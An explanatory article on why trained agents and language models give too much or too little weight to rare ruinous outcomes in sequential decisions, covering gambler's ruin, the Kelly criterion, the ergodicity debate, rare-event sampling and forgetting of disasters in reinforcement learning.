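# Why trained agents misweight catastrophic tail outcomes in sequential games

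## What it means to misweight a ruinous outcome

A trained agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by a rule it learned from data or experience, rather than one written by hand. Such agents play games, trade, steer robots and operate other software. In many of these tasks, each move carries a small chance of a loss that ends the task, such as bankruptcy, a wrecked machine or a lost war. Compared with a careful player, some trained agents take too many of these risks and others take too few. How common these errors are and what causes them are open questions.

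Reinforcement learners improve by trial and error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard picture for students. The agent takes an action, and its environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that indicates how good that state is. From many such rewards, the agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. A rollout is one complete run of a policy through a task.

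Language models first learn to predict text, but they can also serve as policies. A surrounding program describes the situation to the model in words, carries out the action the model writes, and reports the result. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that rewards can then shape the model's behavior in two ways. The program can include past actions and rewards in the text the model reads, which leaves the network unchanged, or further training can use the rewards to change the network.

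A sequential game is a decision problem with several moves, in which earlier results shape later options. The opponent may be another player, as in chess, or only chance. Ruin is a loss that ends play or that the player cannot recover from. Mathematicians call a state that cannot be left an absorbing state, and ruin is the usual example. An improbable ruin is a tail outcome, meaning one that is both rare and extreme.

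### A delivery robot with two routes

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for every time step on the way. The safe route takes 20 steps, so it earns 80 points. The short route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A completed short trip earns 90 points and a fatal one earns nothing. The trip's expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is therefore 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points.

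On a single trip, then, the short route wins. Over a working life it loses, because a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. The robot collects 90 points for its tenth short trip only if it has survived all ten, and the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times. Adding up every trip it could ever make gives

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 90 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 8,910 points.

The short route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the contract, while the safe route adds 80 points a trip for as long as the robot runs. The short route is still ahead after 22 trips, by 1,767 points to 1,760, but after 23 the safe route leads by 1,840 to 1,839.

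Comparing the routes trip for trip favors the safe one, though, because a short trip takes half the time. Over the same amount of time, the robot in the crowd makes two trips for every one the other makes, which delays the crossover to about 190 short trips. By then, only about 15% of the robots on the short route would still be running.

| Short trips made | Robots still running | Short route, expected total | Safe route, same number of trips | Safe route, same elapsed time |
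|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 | 400 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 | 920 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 190 | 15% | 7,590 | 15,200 | 7,600 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The survivors' scores are misleading. A robot that survives 23 short trips has 2,070 points, well above its cautious twin's total, but its own record doesn't show that one robot in five did not survive.

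The example also gives "weight" a definite meaning. Suppose the contract fixes the number of trips and the aim is the highest expected total. Going through the crowd gains about 9 points now, but the risk of a crash lowers expected later earnings by 1%. The trade is worthwhile only when later earnings are less than about 910 points, which is true only for the last eleven trips. The correct weight of a crash therefore depends on how much the robot could still earn. It also depends on the standard used, and whether a careful player should maximize an expected total at all is a question for the mathematics of ruin and growth.

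### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the robot has a contract for 200 trips and drives through the crowd every time. Its expected total is about 7,700 points, compared with 16,000 for the safe route. At least four faults could produce this behavior.

The robot's estimate of the danger may be wrong. If it has learned a figure of 1 in 1,000, the short route appears to be worth about 16,300 points, and taking it is a sound decision based on false information. Or the robot may estimate the danger correctly but give it too little weight when choosing, say by treating a crash as one missed delivery when it forfeits every delivery left on the contract. The trainers also may not have rewarded survival. If they scored each trip separately and put a fresh robot at the depot after every crash, the short route is the best policy under their score. Finally, the robot may have planned to take the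 safe route but steered badly and ended up in the crowd. An overcautious robot that avoids a harmless crowd could have any of these faults in reverse.

Watching more trips will not settle which fault the robot has. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function, which states its goal, and a planner, which turns that goal into a policy. The paper proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The reckless robot could be a sensible planner that cares only about the present trip, or a terrible planner that cares about survival above all. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because an account in which the agent has the opposite goal and plans backwards is about as simple as the reasonable one. Observing the agent in more environments need not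 remove the ambiguity either, so experimenters need information from outside the behavior. They often have it for trained agents, since they may know the training reward, and they can alter the situation and question a language model.

The simplest way to check an agent's beliefs is to tell it the true odds. If the robot changes route once it has the 1% figure, its original choice was due to a wrong estimate. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) makes a similar comparison, giving language models some gambles with the odds stated and others where they must infer the odds from a list of past outcomes. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose similarly in both cases. Reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters moved sharply away from the choices of an idealized economic agent when they had only the past outcomes. Many models chose more rationally with 100 past outcomes than with 20.

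One can also ask a model for its probability directly, provided the answer reflects what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases drawn from kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. It could for the most capable models, and the probabilities those models stated were relatively good measures of it. Weaker models were much less predictable. Models' beliefs also changed as they reasoned, so the answer can depend on when one asks.

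Wrong beliefs can make an agent too cautious. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. The model's hazard probabilities were initially off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge picks whichever of two described outcomes is closer to what really happened. They used the Bradley-Terry objective, a common way to learn from such comparisons, which raises the probability of each winner relative to the loser. An outcome can win because it resembles what happened, even if it never occurs itself. After training, the model placed between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never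 occurred in the simulated variations of the case at hand. Its hazard estimates rose, and because the safety threshold stayed the same, safe pushes failed the check. The harm to decisions was modest, about 3 points of utility per decision, and mostly disappeared when the researchers removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list.

To find out whether an agent misweights a belief it already has, hold the evidence fixed and change only the stakes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small language models. They first asked each model for a probability, with no mention of any decision. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence together with two costs, and asked for a probability and a choice. With costs like these, acting is right when the probability of the event is at least

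cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

In one of their cases, giving a struggling student needless support counts as a loss of 100 and missing a dropout as a loss of 1,000, so support is warranted when the risk of dropout is above 9.1%. A model underweights the loss from a missed dropout if it estimates the risk at 20% and withholds support, and overweights it if it estimates the risk at 5% and provides support.

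When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The probabilities also shifted when stakes were introduced, by far more than random variation would explain, so the stakes had affected the models' beliefs. When the models reasoned in writing first, three of the six contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of choices. That pattern looks more like calculation errors than a stable attitude to risk, and a study that recorded only final choices could easily have confused the two.

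Researchers can check whether a training objective leaves out survival by working out the best possible policy under the training reward and seeing whether it, too, goes through the crowd. Questioning the agent will not reveal the omission. Resets make it easy to overlook. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that restarting an agent after a set number of steps caps the chance of irreversible failure within any one run, whereas an agent that is never restarted and can never fully avoid the hazard is certain to end in the absorbing state. A robot that trains in runs of ten trips crashes in fewer than one run in ten. Retraining it on runs of 200 trips, with nothing else changed, would show whether the scoring was the problem.

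The remaining case is a sound plan carried out badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a textbook example, in which an agent must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff and makes some moves at random to explore. Q-learning, a standard method, correctly finds that the shortest path runs along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off during training because of its random moves. SARSA, another standard method, counts the random moves as part of the policy and learns a path further from the edge. If the falls stop when the random moves do, the random moves caused them, not a mistake about the route.

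Language models show a similar split between what they write and what they do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that 89% of a model's written rationales identified the right machine in a slot-machine problem. The paper scores the model's actions separately and calls its failure to act on correct rationales a "knowing-doing gap". *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) highlights three failures in a grid maze where the model correctly reports that a wall blocks its way and then walks into it.

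Experimenters can test for this fault by doing the other steps for the agent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the model both the plan and the facts, so any remaining errors must be errors of execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) instead enforced the model's plan. Without enforcement, agents on simulated household tasks carried out their declared steps in order in only 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model, and hardly ever when the plan had more than eight steps. When a program matched to the type of plan controlled the execution, the success rate rose from 48% to 92%.

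### Three proposed causes

This kind of diagnosis identifies what went wrong in the agent but not what caused it. Researchers have proposed three broad causes.

One possible cause is the training distribution, the range of situations the agent learned from. Disasters are rare, so an agent may meet few or none in training. For example, there is a 37% chance that 100 training trips through the crowd include no crash. A natural test is to change how often disasters occur in training while keeping the reward the same.

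Another cause is reward design, since the reward may penalize ruin by the wrong amount or not at all. The test for this reverses the previous one by keeping the experience and changing the objective. Shi and colleagues did this when they trained a second copy of their model on the same comparisons, with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule. The second copy did not develop the inflated hazards, so the data cannot have been the cause.

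The remaining candidate is limited reasoning. An agent may have the right facts and the right goal but not look far enough ahead to see where a move leads. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and varies only the planning method, on questions that require following a chain of links through a database. When the model took whichever next step looked best, accuracy fell quickly as the chain got longer. Forcing a correct first step made all the methods perform equally well, and forcing a step into a trap made all of them fail. These results trace the failures to early, shortsighted commitments, though they apply to ruin only by analogy, because a trap in this task leads to nothing worse than a wrong answer.

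The causes do not correspond one-to-one with the failures. A false belief about danger can come from sparse data or, as with the cube, from the training objective. Poor foresight can make an agent underweight a risk even when it states the probability correctly. The causes researchers can isolate also depend on the kind of system they study. They can control both the training data and the reward of a small reinforcement learner, and they can set how far ahead a game-playing program searches. Outsiders who study a commercial language model usually know neither its data nor its rewards and can vary only the questions, so experiments that retrain open models are especially informative.

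### Why "misweight" and not "undervalue"

Agents can give ruin too much weight or too little, and saying that they undervalue it would assume an answer to the question under study. The delivery robot gives a crash too little weight if it goes through the crowd on the first trip of a long contract, and too much if it takes the safe route on the last trip, where it gives up 9 points even though it has no future earnings left to protect.

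Measurements of language models also show no consistent lean toward or away from risk. A *risk-neutral* agent finds a gamble exactly as good as getting its expected value for certain. A risk-averse agent would accept a smaller certain amount instead of the gamble, and a risk-seeking agent would require a larger one. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested five models on thirteen realistic scenarios and found that most models were close to risk-neutral on most scenarios, though Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse on six. Risk aversion is not an error in itself, since a person with much to lose may have good reason to accept the smaller certain amount.

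The direction of a model's bias can depend on the question. *OptimismBench* (2026) gave seven models matched scenarios, and all seven rated an opportunity as more significant than an equally framed risk. But when asked how strongly they would recommend acting, six of the seven leaned toward doing nothing.

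## How much weight ruin deserves

Judging whether an agent takes too many or too few risks requires knowing what a careful player would do. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proposed several conflicting answers, all based on the same arithmetic of repeated risk.

### How small risks add up

If every move carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n moves is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the delivery robot's 1% risk per move, 1 player in 23,000 survives 1,000 moves. Making each move ten times safer lets a player last about ten times as long, but ruin still comes eventually. To have a chance of surviving forever, a player must keep lowering the risk. Someone who starts at 1% and halves the risk after every move faces risks that add up to 2%, and so has a 98% chance of avoiding ruin forever.

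The chance of ruin often depends on reserves as well. In the classic gambler's ruin problem, a player stakes one unit a round at even odds, wins each round with probability w, and stops only when the money is gone. Let r be the chance that the bankroll ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the player loses the next round, or the player wins it and later falls two units, which has a chance of r × r. So

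r = (1 − w) + w r².

The solutions are 1 and (1 − w)/w, and in a game that favors the player (1 − w)/w is the right one. A player with b units has to fall one unit b times over, which gives

chance of ruin = ((1 − w)/w)ᵇ.

With a 51% chance of winning each round, a player who bets one unit per round forever has about a 67% chance of ruin when starting with 10 units and about a 2% chance when starting with 100. In a fair or unfavorable game, ruin is certain for any bankroll. The risk depends on the size of the bankroll relative to the stake, so a player with 100 units who bets ten at a time also faces a 67% chance of ruin.

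### A favorable bet that makes most players poorer

Many investments and some games multiply a player's wealth instead of adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, considers a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes 40% on tails. Starting from $100, the player ends up with $150 or $60, an average of $105, so the expected gain is 5%. After two tosses, the equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has grown by another 5%, to $110.25, but three of the four results are losses.

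One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss, while the average grows by 5%. After 100 tosses the average is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and only 14% of players are ahead. After 1,000 tosses about 1 player in 7,000 is ahead. The average is high because of a few enormous winners. At 100 tosses, more than half of it comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 runs.

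A player who can choose how much to stake can do better. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out which fixed share of wealth gives the fastest long-run growth, and gamblers now call it the Kelly fraction. Suppose the player stakes a share a on each toss and keeps the rest. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5a and tails by 1 − 0.4a, so one of each multiplies it by

(1 + 0.5a)(1 − 0.4a) = 1 + 0.1a − 0.2a².

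This is highest at a = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Staking a quarter of one's wealth multiplies it by 1.0125 every two tosses, which is growth of about 0.6% a toss. At a = 0.5 the gains and losses cancel, and above that typical wealth shrinks even though every bet is favorable. Expected wealth, however, grows by 5% of the amount staked on each toss, so it is highest when the player stakes everything.

| Share staked | Expected growth per toss | Typical growth per toss | Expected wealth after 100 tosses, from $100 | Typical wealth after 100 tosses |
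|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | $186 | $159 |
| 25% | 1.3% | 0.6% | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | $1,181 | $100 |
| 75% | 3.8% | −1.9% | $3,970 | $15 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

For a bet at even odds, the Kelly fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Miller (2025) derives this in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games*. In the 51% game, the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. A one-unit bet is 10% of a ten-unit bankroll, five times the Kelly stake, but only 1% of a hundred-unit bankroll, half the Kelly stake, so the player with the smaller bankroll is in much more danger.

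### When maximizing expected value protects survival

Whether maximizing expected value leads to ruin, as it does in the coin toss, depends on how earnings accumulate. The delivery robot earns a fixed sum per trip, so on a long contract, maximizing its expected total favors the safe route. The absorbing state needs no special treatment as long as the agent counts earnings over the whole horizon and has a safe way to keep earning.

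That protection disappears when wealth multiplies. Kelly considered a gambler who stakes everything on each of a series of even-money bets. If the chance of winning each bet is 60%, only about 1 gambler in 27,000 still has any money after 20 bets. But that gambler has a million times the starting sum, so expected wealth is 38 times the starting sum. Each further bet multiplies the expected number of survivors by 0.6 and doubles their wealth, which raises expected wealth by 20%. Being broke is an absorbing state in this game too, yet staking everything gives the highest expected wealth at every horizon.

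Kelly also gave the opposite case, in which a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should then maximize his expected winnings on every bet.

An agent that stakes everything in a game where wealth multiplies may therefore be planning perfectly to maximize expected wealth. In that case, any fault is in the goal, and economists have argued for decades about what the goal should be instead.

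### The dispute over growth

Kelly proposed maximizing the long-run growth rate. A player who does so will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. Kelly argued that this holds however much the gambler values money, because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up and the law of large numbers applies to them. He conceded that the argument requires an endless game. If play stops after a set number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

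Peters used the growth rate to criticize economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average across many players. Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic, because the average across players grows while nearly every individual goes broke. Standard economic theory has people maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to them. Peters objects that this averages over copies of oneself in parallel universes, whose winnings one can never share. Ergodicity economics, the school that grew out of this work, recommends maximizing one player's growth rate over time. This means maximizing the average logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, and the average amount of wealth when they add.

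Paul Samuelson, the best-known critic of Kelly's rule, accepted its mathematics but rejected it as advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), he grants that a player who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will almost surely beat one who follows his own tastes for risk, if the game is long enough. But he argues that someone who dreads a rare bad outcome, or longs for a rare good one, can reasonably give up the likely win.

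Kelly betting can lose almost the whole bankroll even when every bet is favorable. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly betting but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage and a starting bankroll of 1,000. The median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, and 166 runs ended above 100,000. But 130 runs ended without a profit, and the worst ended at 18, a loss of 98%. Staking half the Kelly amount reduced the median to 8,043, but only 46 runs ended without a profit, and the worst ended at 145.

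*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that long-run results can also take many plays to appear, especially when bets are risky. In Peters's coin toss, a player staking the Kelly fraction has only a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses. It takes nearly 900 tosses to raise that to 95%.

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply to Peters. They argue that expected utility needs no parallel universes, because anyone deciding under uncertainty has to imagine outcomes that will never happen. They also give a counterexample to the growth standard, in which wealth starts at $10,000 and changes over three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves far less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. B ends at $10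 million more than 99.9% of the time, and almost anyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because it loses three powers of ten per round while B loses about 19 on average, a gain of almost one minus an average of 20 from the rare collapse.

The example works because a collapse is very unlikely within three rounds. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, B would collapse about once every 10,000 and would fall faster than A, as its lower growth rate implies. The growth rate is therefore a good guide only for a player who will probably stay long enough to see a collapse.

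Experiments with people have not settled the matter. Peters reports a Copenhagen study in which the same participants made 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted money and 312 between gambles that multiplied it. They were more cautious when money multiplied, as ergodicity economics predicts. Doctor and colleagues point out that the participants' pay depended on ten randomly drawn rounds combined, and that people find the results of repeated multiplication harder to foresee. A dislike of unclear odds would produce the same caution. Even evidence that people maximize growth would not show that they should.

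Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the school has made few testable predictions, but also shows that, for an investor dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one, the growth standard recommends the same portfolio as expected utility with a relative risk aversion of 1. Economists often use relative risk aversion to describe a person's caution with a single number. A person with a value of 0 maximizes expected wealth, and one with a value of 1 maximizes the average logarithm of wealth.

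The same holds for the coin toss, where the best stake is 25% with a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2 it is about 12%, and with any value below about ¼ the best choice is to stake everything. Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, thought that a square root would also work. That corresponds to a risk aversion of ½ and a stake of 50%, at which typical wealth does not grow at all.

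*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, L. Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) gives a modern version of Paul Samuelson's objection. It proves that, over a long horizon, a player with a risk aversion below 1 in effect plans for an unusually lucky run, and one with a risk aversion above 1 plans for an unusually unlucky run. Each behaves like a Kelly player with distorted beliefs. In the coin toss, the player who maximizes expected wealth bets like a Kelly player who expects 71% heads, and the player with a risk aversion of 2 bets like one who expects 47%. We therefore can't tell from a bold player's bets alone whether the player likes risk or has misjudged the coin.

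Eden and colleagues also describe an investor who can hold cash, which loses 3% a period, or a stock that gains 10% with probability 95% and otherwise loses 80%. This investor is nearly risk-neutral about large fortunes but dreads bankruptcy, and so puts only 87% in the stock, even though holding nothing else would almost never end in ruin over a long horizon. A Kelly investor would be more cautious still, with about 82% in the stock. An observer who had seen only prosperous histories would find the first investor's caution puzzling, because the outcomes that explain it hardly ever occur. Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to care so much about events this unlikely.

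### When a losing player should stake everything

All these standards assume that more money is always better. But sometimes a player needs a particular amount, such as to repay a debt due in the morning, and anything less is as bad as nothing. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that if the odds are against such a player, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The house takes its cut from every unit staked, so the player should stake as few units in total as possible.

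The effect is large even when the odds are only slightly unfavorable. These are the chances of turning 50 units into 100 before going broke:

| Chance of winning each round | One bet of 50 units | Repeated bets of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 88% |

Kuszmaul (2026) explains in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* that in a fair game, every strategy has the same probability, 1/m, of multiplying the bankroll by m, as long as the player continues until reaching that target or going broke. In a losing game, a player who bets everything to reach a target may be giving ruin the right weight, because a series of small bets would very probably end in ruin anyway.

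Borrowing changes the calculation again, since a bankrupt player does not pay losses greater than the money they own. Kuszmaul shows that a player who makes only fair bets, but can risk up to L times the money they own, has a probability close to 1/m^(1/L) of multiplying that money by m. With L = 10, the chance of a thousandfold gain is about 50%, compared with 1 in 1,000 without borrowing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers increased its shareholders' equity about eightfold between 1995 and 2008, when its leverage was above 20. In Kuszmaul's deliberately simple model, fair bets could achieve this about 90% of the time. Lehman then went bankrupt with a net worth of roughly minus $150 billion. Years of profit are therefore weak evidence that a borrower has weighed ruin properly, and whether the risk was a mistake depends on whose losses one counts.

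### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Some losses, unlike the loss of a bankroll, have no obvious limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it a tenth as likely. A loss of 10 then adds as much to the expected loss as a loss of 100 or 1,000, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that an honest learner's expected loss can have no upper limit. This happens when the learner is sufficiently averse to risk and does not know how variable the world is, because that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in the learner's forecasts, even after updating on the data. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem, and where it holds, ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be used to make the decision (Nordhaus, 2010). *An Analysis of the Dismal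 Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly but finds the theorem's conditions too narrow for many kinds of uncertainty. The result also depends on the assumption that the harm of losing wealth grows without bound as wealth approaches zero.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each giving ten times as many years with a probability 0.1% lower. Each trade looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living at all is less than 1 in 10²¹. A theory is *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a vast one. It is *timid* if at some point it refuses any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and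 Thomas prove that every theory is reckless, timid or inconsistent, meaning that it can rate A above B and B above C without rating A above C.

The same choice arises for losses. A negatively reckless person accepts many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering that lasts sufficiently longer. A negatively timid person turns down a deal that would make suffering far shorter but slightly more likely. Someone who maximizes expected value will be negatively reckless if losses can be unboundedly bad, and negatively timid if they cannot. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially implausible, since additional years of misery do not seem to matter less and less.

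In a game where the player can lose only the bankroll, a player who maximizes expected wealth avoids the paradox about losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything lowers that player's expected wealth by a millionth of the bankroll. A Kelly player maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a Kelly player refuses any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the reward. The same rule applied to the risk of death would rule out ordinary activities such as crossing a road.

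Another proposal is to ignore any probability below a small cutoff, but this can fail badly over many moves. An agent that ignores a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin on every move has a 63% chance of ruin within 10,000 moves. A cutoff can only work if the agent applies it to the total risk of its policy.

### What counts as a mistake

The same choice can be right for one aim and wrong for another, as two bets show.

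| Player's aim | Best stake on the coin toss | A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, in return for 1% more wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected wealth | 100% | Accept |
| Expected utility, risk aversion ½ | 50% | Accept |
| Highest long-run growth (risk aversion 1) | 25% | Refuse |
| Expected utility, risk aversion 2 | 12% | Refuse |
| Best chance of reaching a target | Depends on the target and the tosses left | Depends on the target |

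A 60% stake on the coin toss is too small to maximize expected wealth and too large for the fastest growth. An experimenter has to specify the agent's goal before calling the stake a mistake, for instance by telling the agent to maximize its expected winnings. A Kelly stake, which gives the fastest growth, would then be an error even though it protects the bankroll.

Any player in the table who has no target to reach would be wrong to refuse the coin toss however small the stake, because even the cautious players gain from a small bet. Such a player would also be wrong to bet at even odds on a game with a 49% chance of winning. A player who stakes 10% of the bankroll one day and 90% the next, with the same odds, bankroll and aim, has made a mistake at least once, whatever the aim is.

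## Rare disasters in training samples

A player who knows the odds can calculate how much weight to give ruin, but a reinforcement learner usually has to estimate an action's value from the results of past attempts at it. If the worst outcome is rare, most learners will not have experienced it.

Suppose an action pays 1 point, except that once in 1,000 tries, on average, it loses 2,000. Its expected value is

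0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.001,

so an agent that wants the highest expected total should leave it alone. Now let many learners try the action 500 times each and take the average result as their estimate. The chance of getting through 500 tries without a loss is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%.

| Losses seen in 500 tries | Share of learners | Estimated value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | +1 |
| 1 | 30% | −3 |
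| 2 | 8% | −7 |
| 3 or more | 1% | −11 or lower |

The learners' estimates average −1.001, which is the action's true value. The typical learner, however, rates the action at +1 and will keep taking it. The others are right to avoid it, but they think it is at least three times as bad as it is. No learner's estimate is near −1, because a single loss moves a learner's average by 4 points. All the learners have a sensible goal and do the arithmetic correctly, so their only fault is a wrong estimate.

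More experience helps slowly. After 3,000 tries, 5% of learners still have not seen a loss. After 10,000 tries, about 3% still rate the action above zero, because they have seen at most four losses when the average is ten. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the general rule. To estimate a probability p with a relative error of e, one needs about

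(1 − p) / (p e²)

samples. For an error of 10%, that means seeing the event about 100 times. An event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 100,000 tries, and one with a chance of 1 in a billion takes 100 billion.

Some learners do worse because they move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result, so old results fade instead of counting equally in a full average. If the fraction is 1%, a loss of 2,000 takes the estimate from +1 to −19, but about 300 ordinary payments bring it back above zero. If the learner kept trying the action, then nearly three-quarters of the time it would rate the action as worth taking, however long it had been learning.

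### The hot stove effect

The learners described so far keep trying the action regardless of the results. Most real learners choose what looks good and avoid what looks bad, which produces the opposite error. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

If the rare loss in the example is 200 instead of 2,000, the action is worth taking, with an expected value of about +0.8. But 18% of learners incur the loss within their first 200 tries, which pulls their average below zero. If they then give up, they get no further evidence and never correct the mistake. A learner whose estimate is too high keeps trying the action, so its error shrinks.

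A learner can underestimate an option without giving up on it entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise it draws only one more. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero, because later draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or about 0.17, after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 only recovers to an expected −2/3 after one more.

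Denrell shows that a learner only partly escapes the problem by allowing for the size of its sample. A Bayesian learner, which starts with a correct distribution of possible values and updates it by the laws of probability, has beliefs that are right on average. But if good early results lead to larger samples and the distributions are bell curves, most such learners still end up with a belief below the average of the values they could have faced.

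Scarce data can make learners too bold or too cautious, and which error is more common depends on how they sample. A learner that gets a fixed number of tries will probably never encounter a rare disaster. One that reacts strongly to early losses may give up an action that is worth its risk.

For the original action, which can lose 2,000 points, a learner is right to quit after the first loss. But it collects only 999 points on average before that loss, so it ends up 1,001 points down. If the loss ruins the learner, it cannot use what it learned.

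### Forgetting disasters after learning to avoid them

Simulation can give an agent more experience of rare disasters, since it can crash thousands of times and start again. But some agents that learned to avoid a disaster in simulation later repeated it.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. These networks usually train on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that may hold only recent ones.

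The researchers built a small game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill that rises to the right. Each turn the player steps left or right, with some random slippage, and earns more the higher it stands. Stepping off either end is fatal. The best policy is simply to go right below a certain height and left above it. The network soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it switched to always going right and kept dying from time to time. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network eventually failed at a constant rate.

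Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the agent's own success. Once it avoids the edge, it stops producing examples of falling, and the old examples leave the replay buffer. Even if the agent keeps every experience, falls make up a shrinking share of its data. Its network then adjusts to fit the situations it still meets, and its estimates near the edge can drift. A larger penalty for falling does not help once the examples are gone.

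Their remedy was a second network, trained to predict whether a disaster would follow within a set number of moves. Dangerous and safe situations were stored separately, and half of each training batch came from each store, so the network kept seeing dangerous ones. The agent received a penalty in proportion to the predicted danger. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with this penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a warning of five moves often came too late to keep the pole up, and a warning of 20 moves worked better. The penalty raised scores in three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, the agent lost lives about as often as before.

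The remedy changed both the agent's memory and its reward, so its success does not show which change mattered. Lipton and colleagues also trained the ordinary agent on disasters more often than they occurred in its memory, without the extra penalty, and saw no improvement. A shortage of examples was evidently not the whole problem, and the agent also seems to have needed a signal that it was near danger.

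Such a signal could also make an agent too cautious. The paper proves that the penalty reduces performance only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. The guarantee is weak for tasks where the best route stays close to danger.

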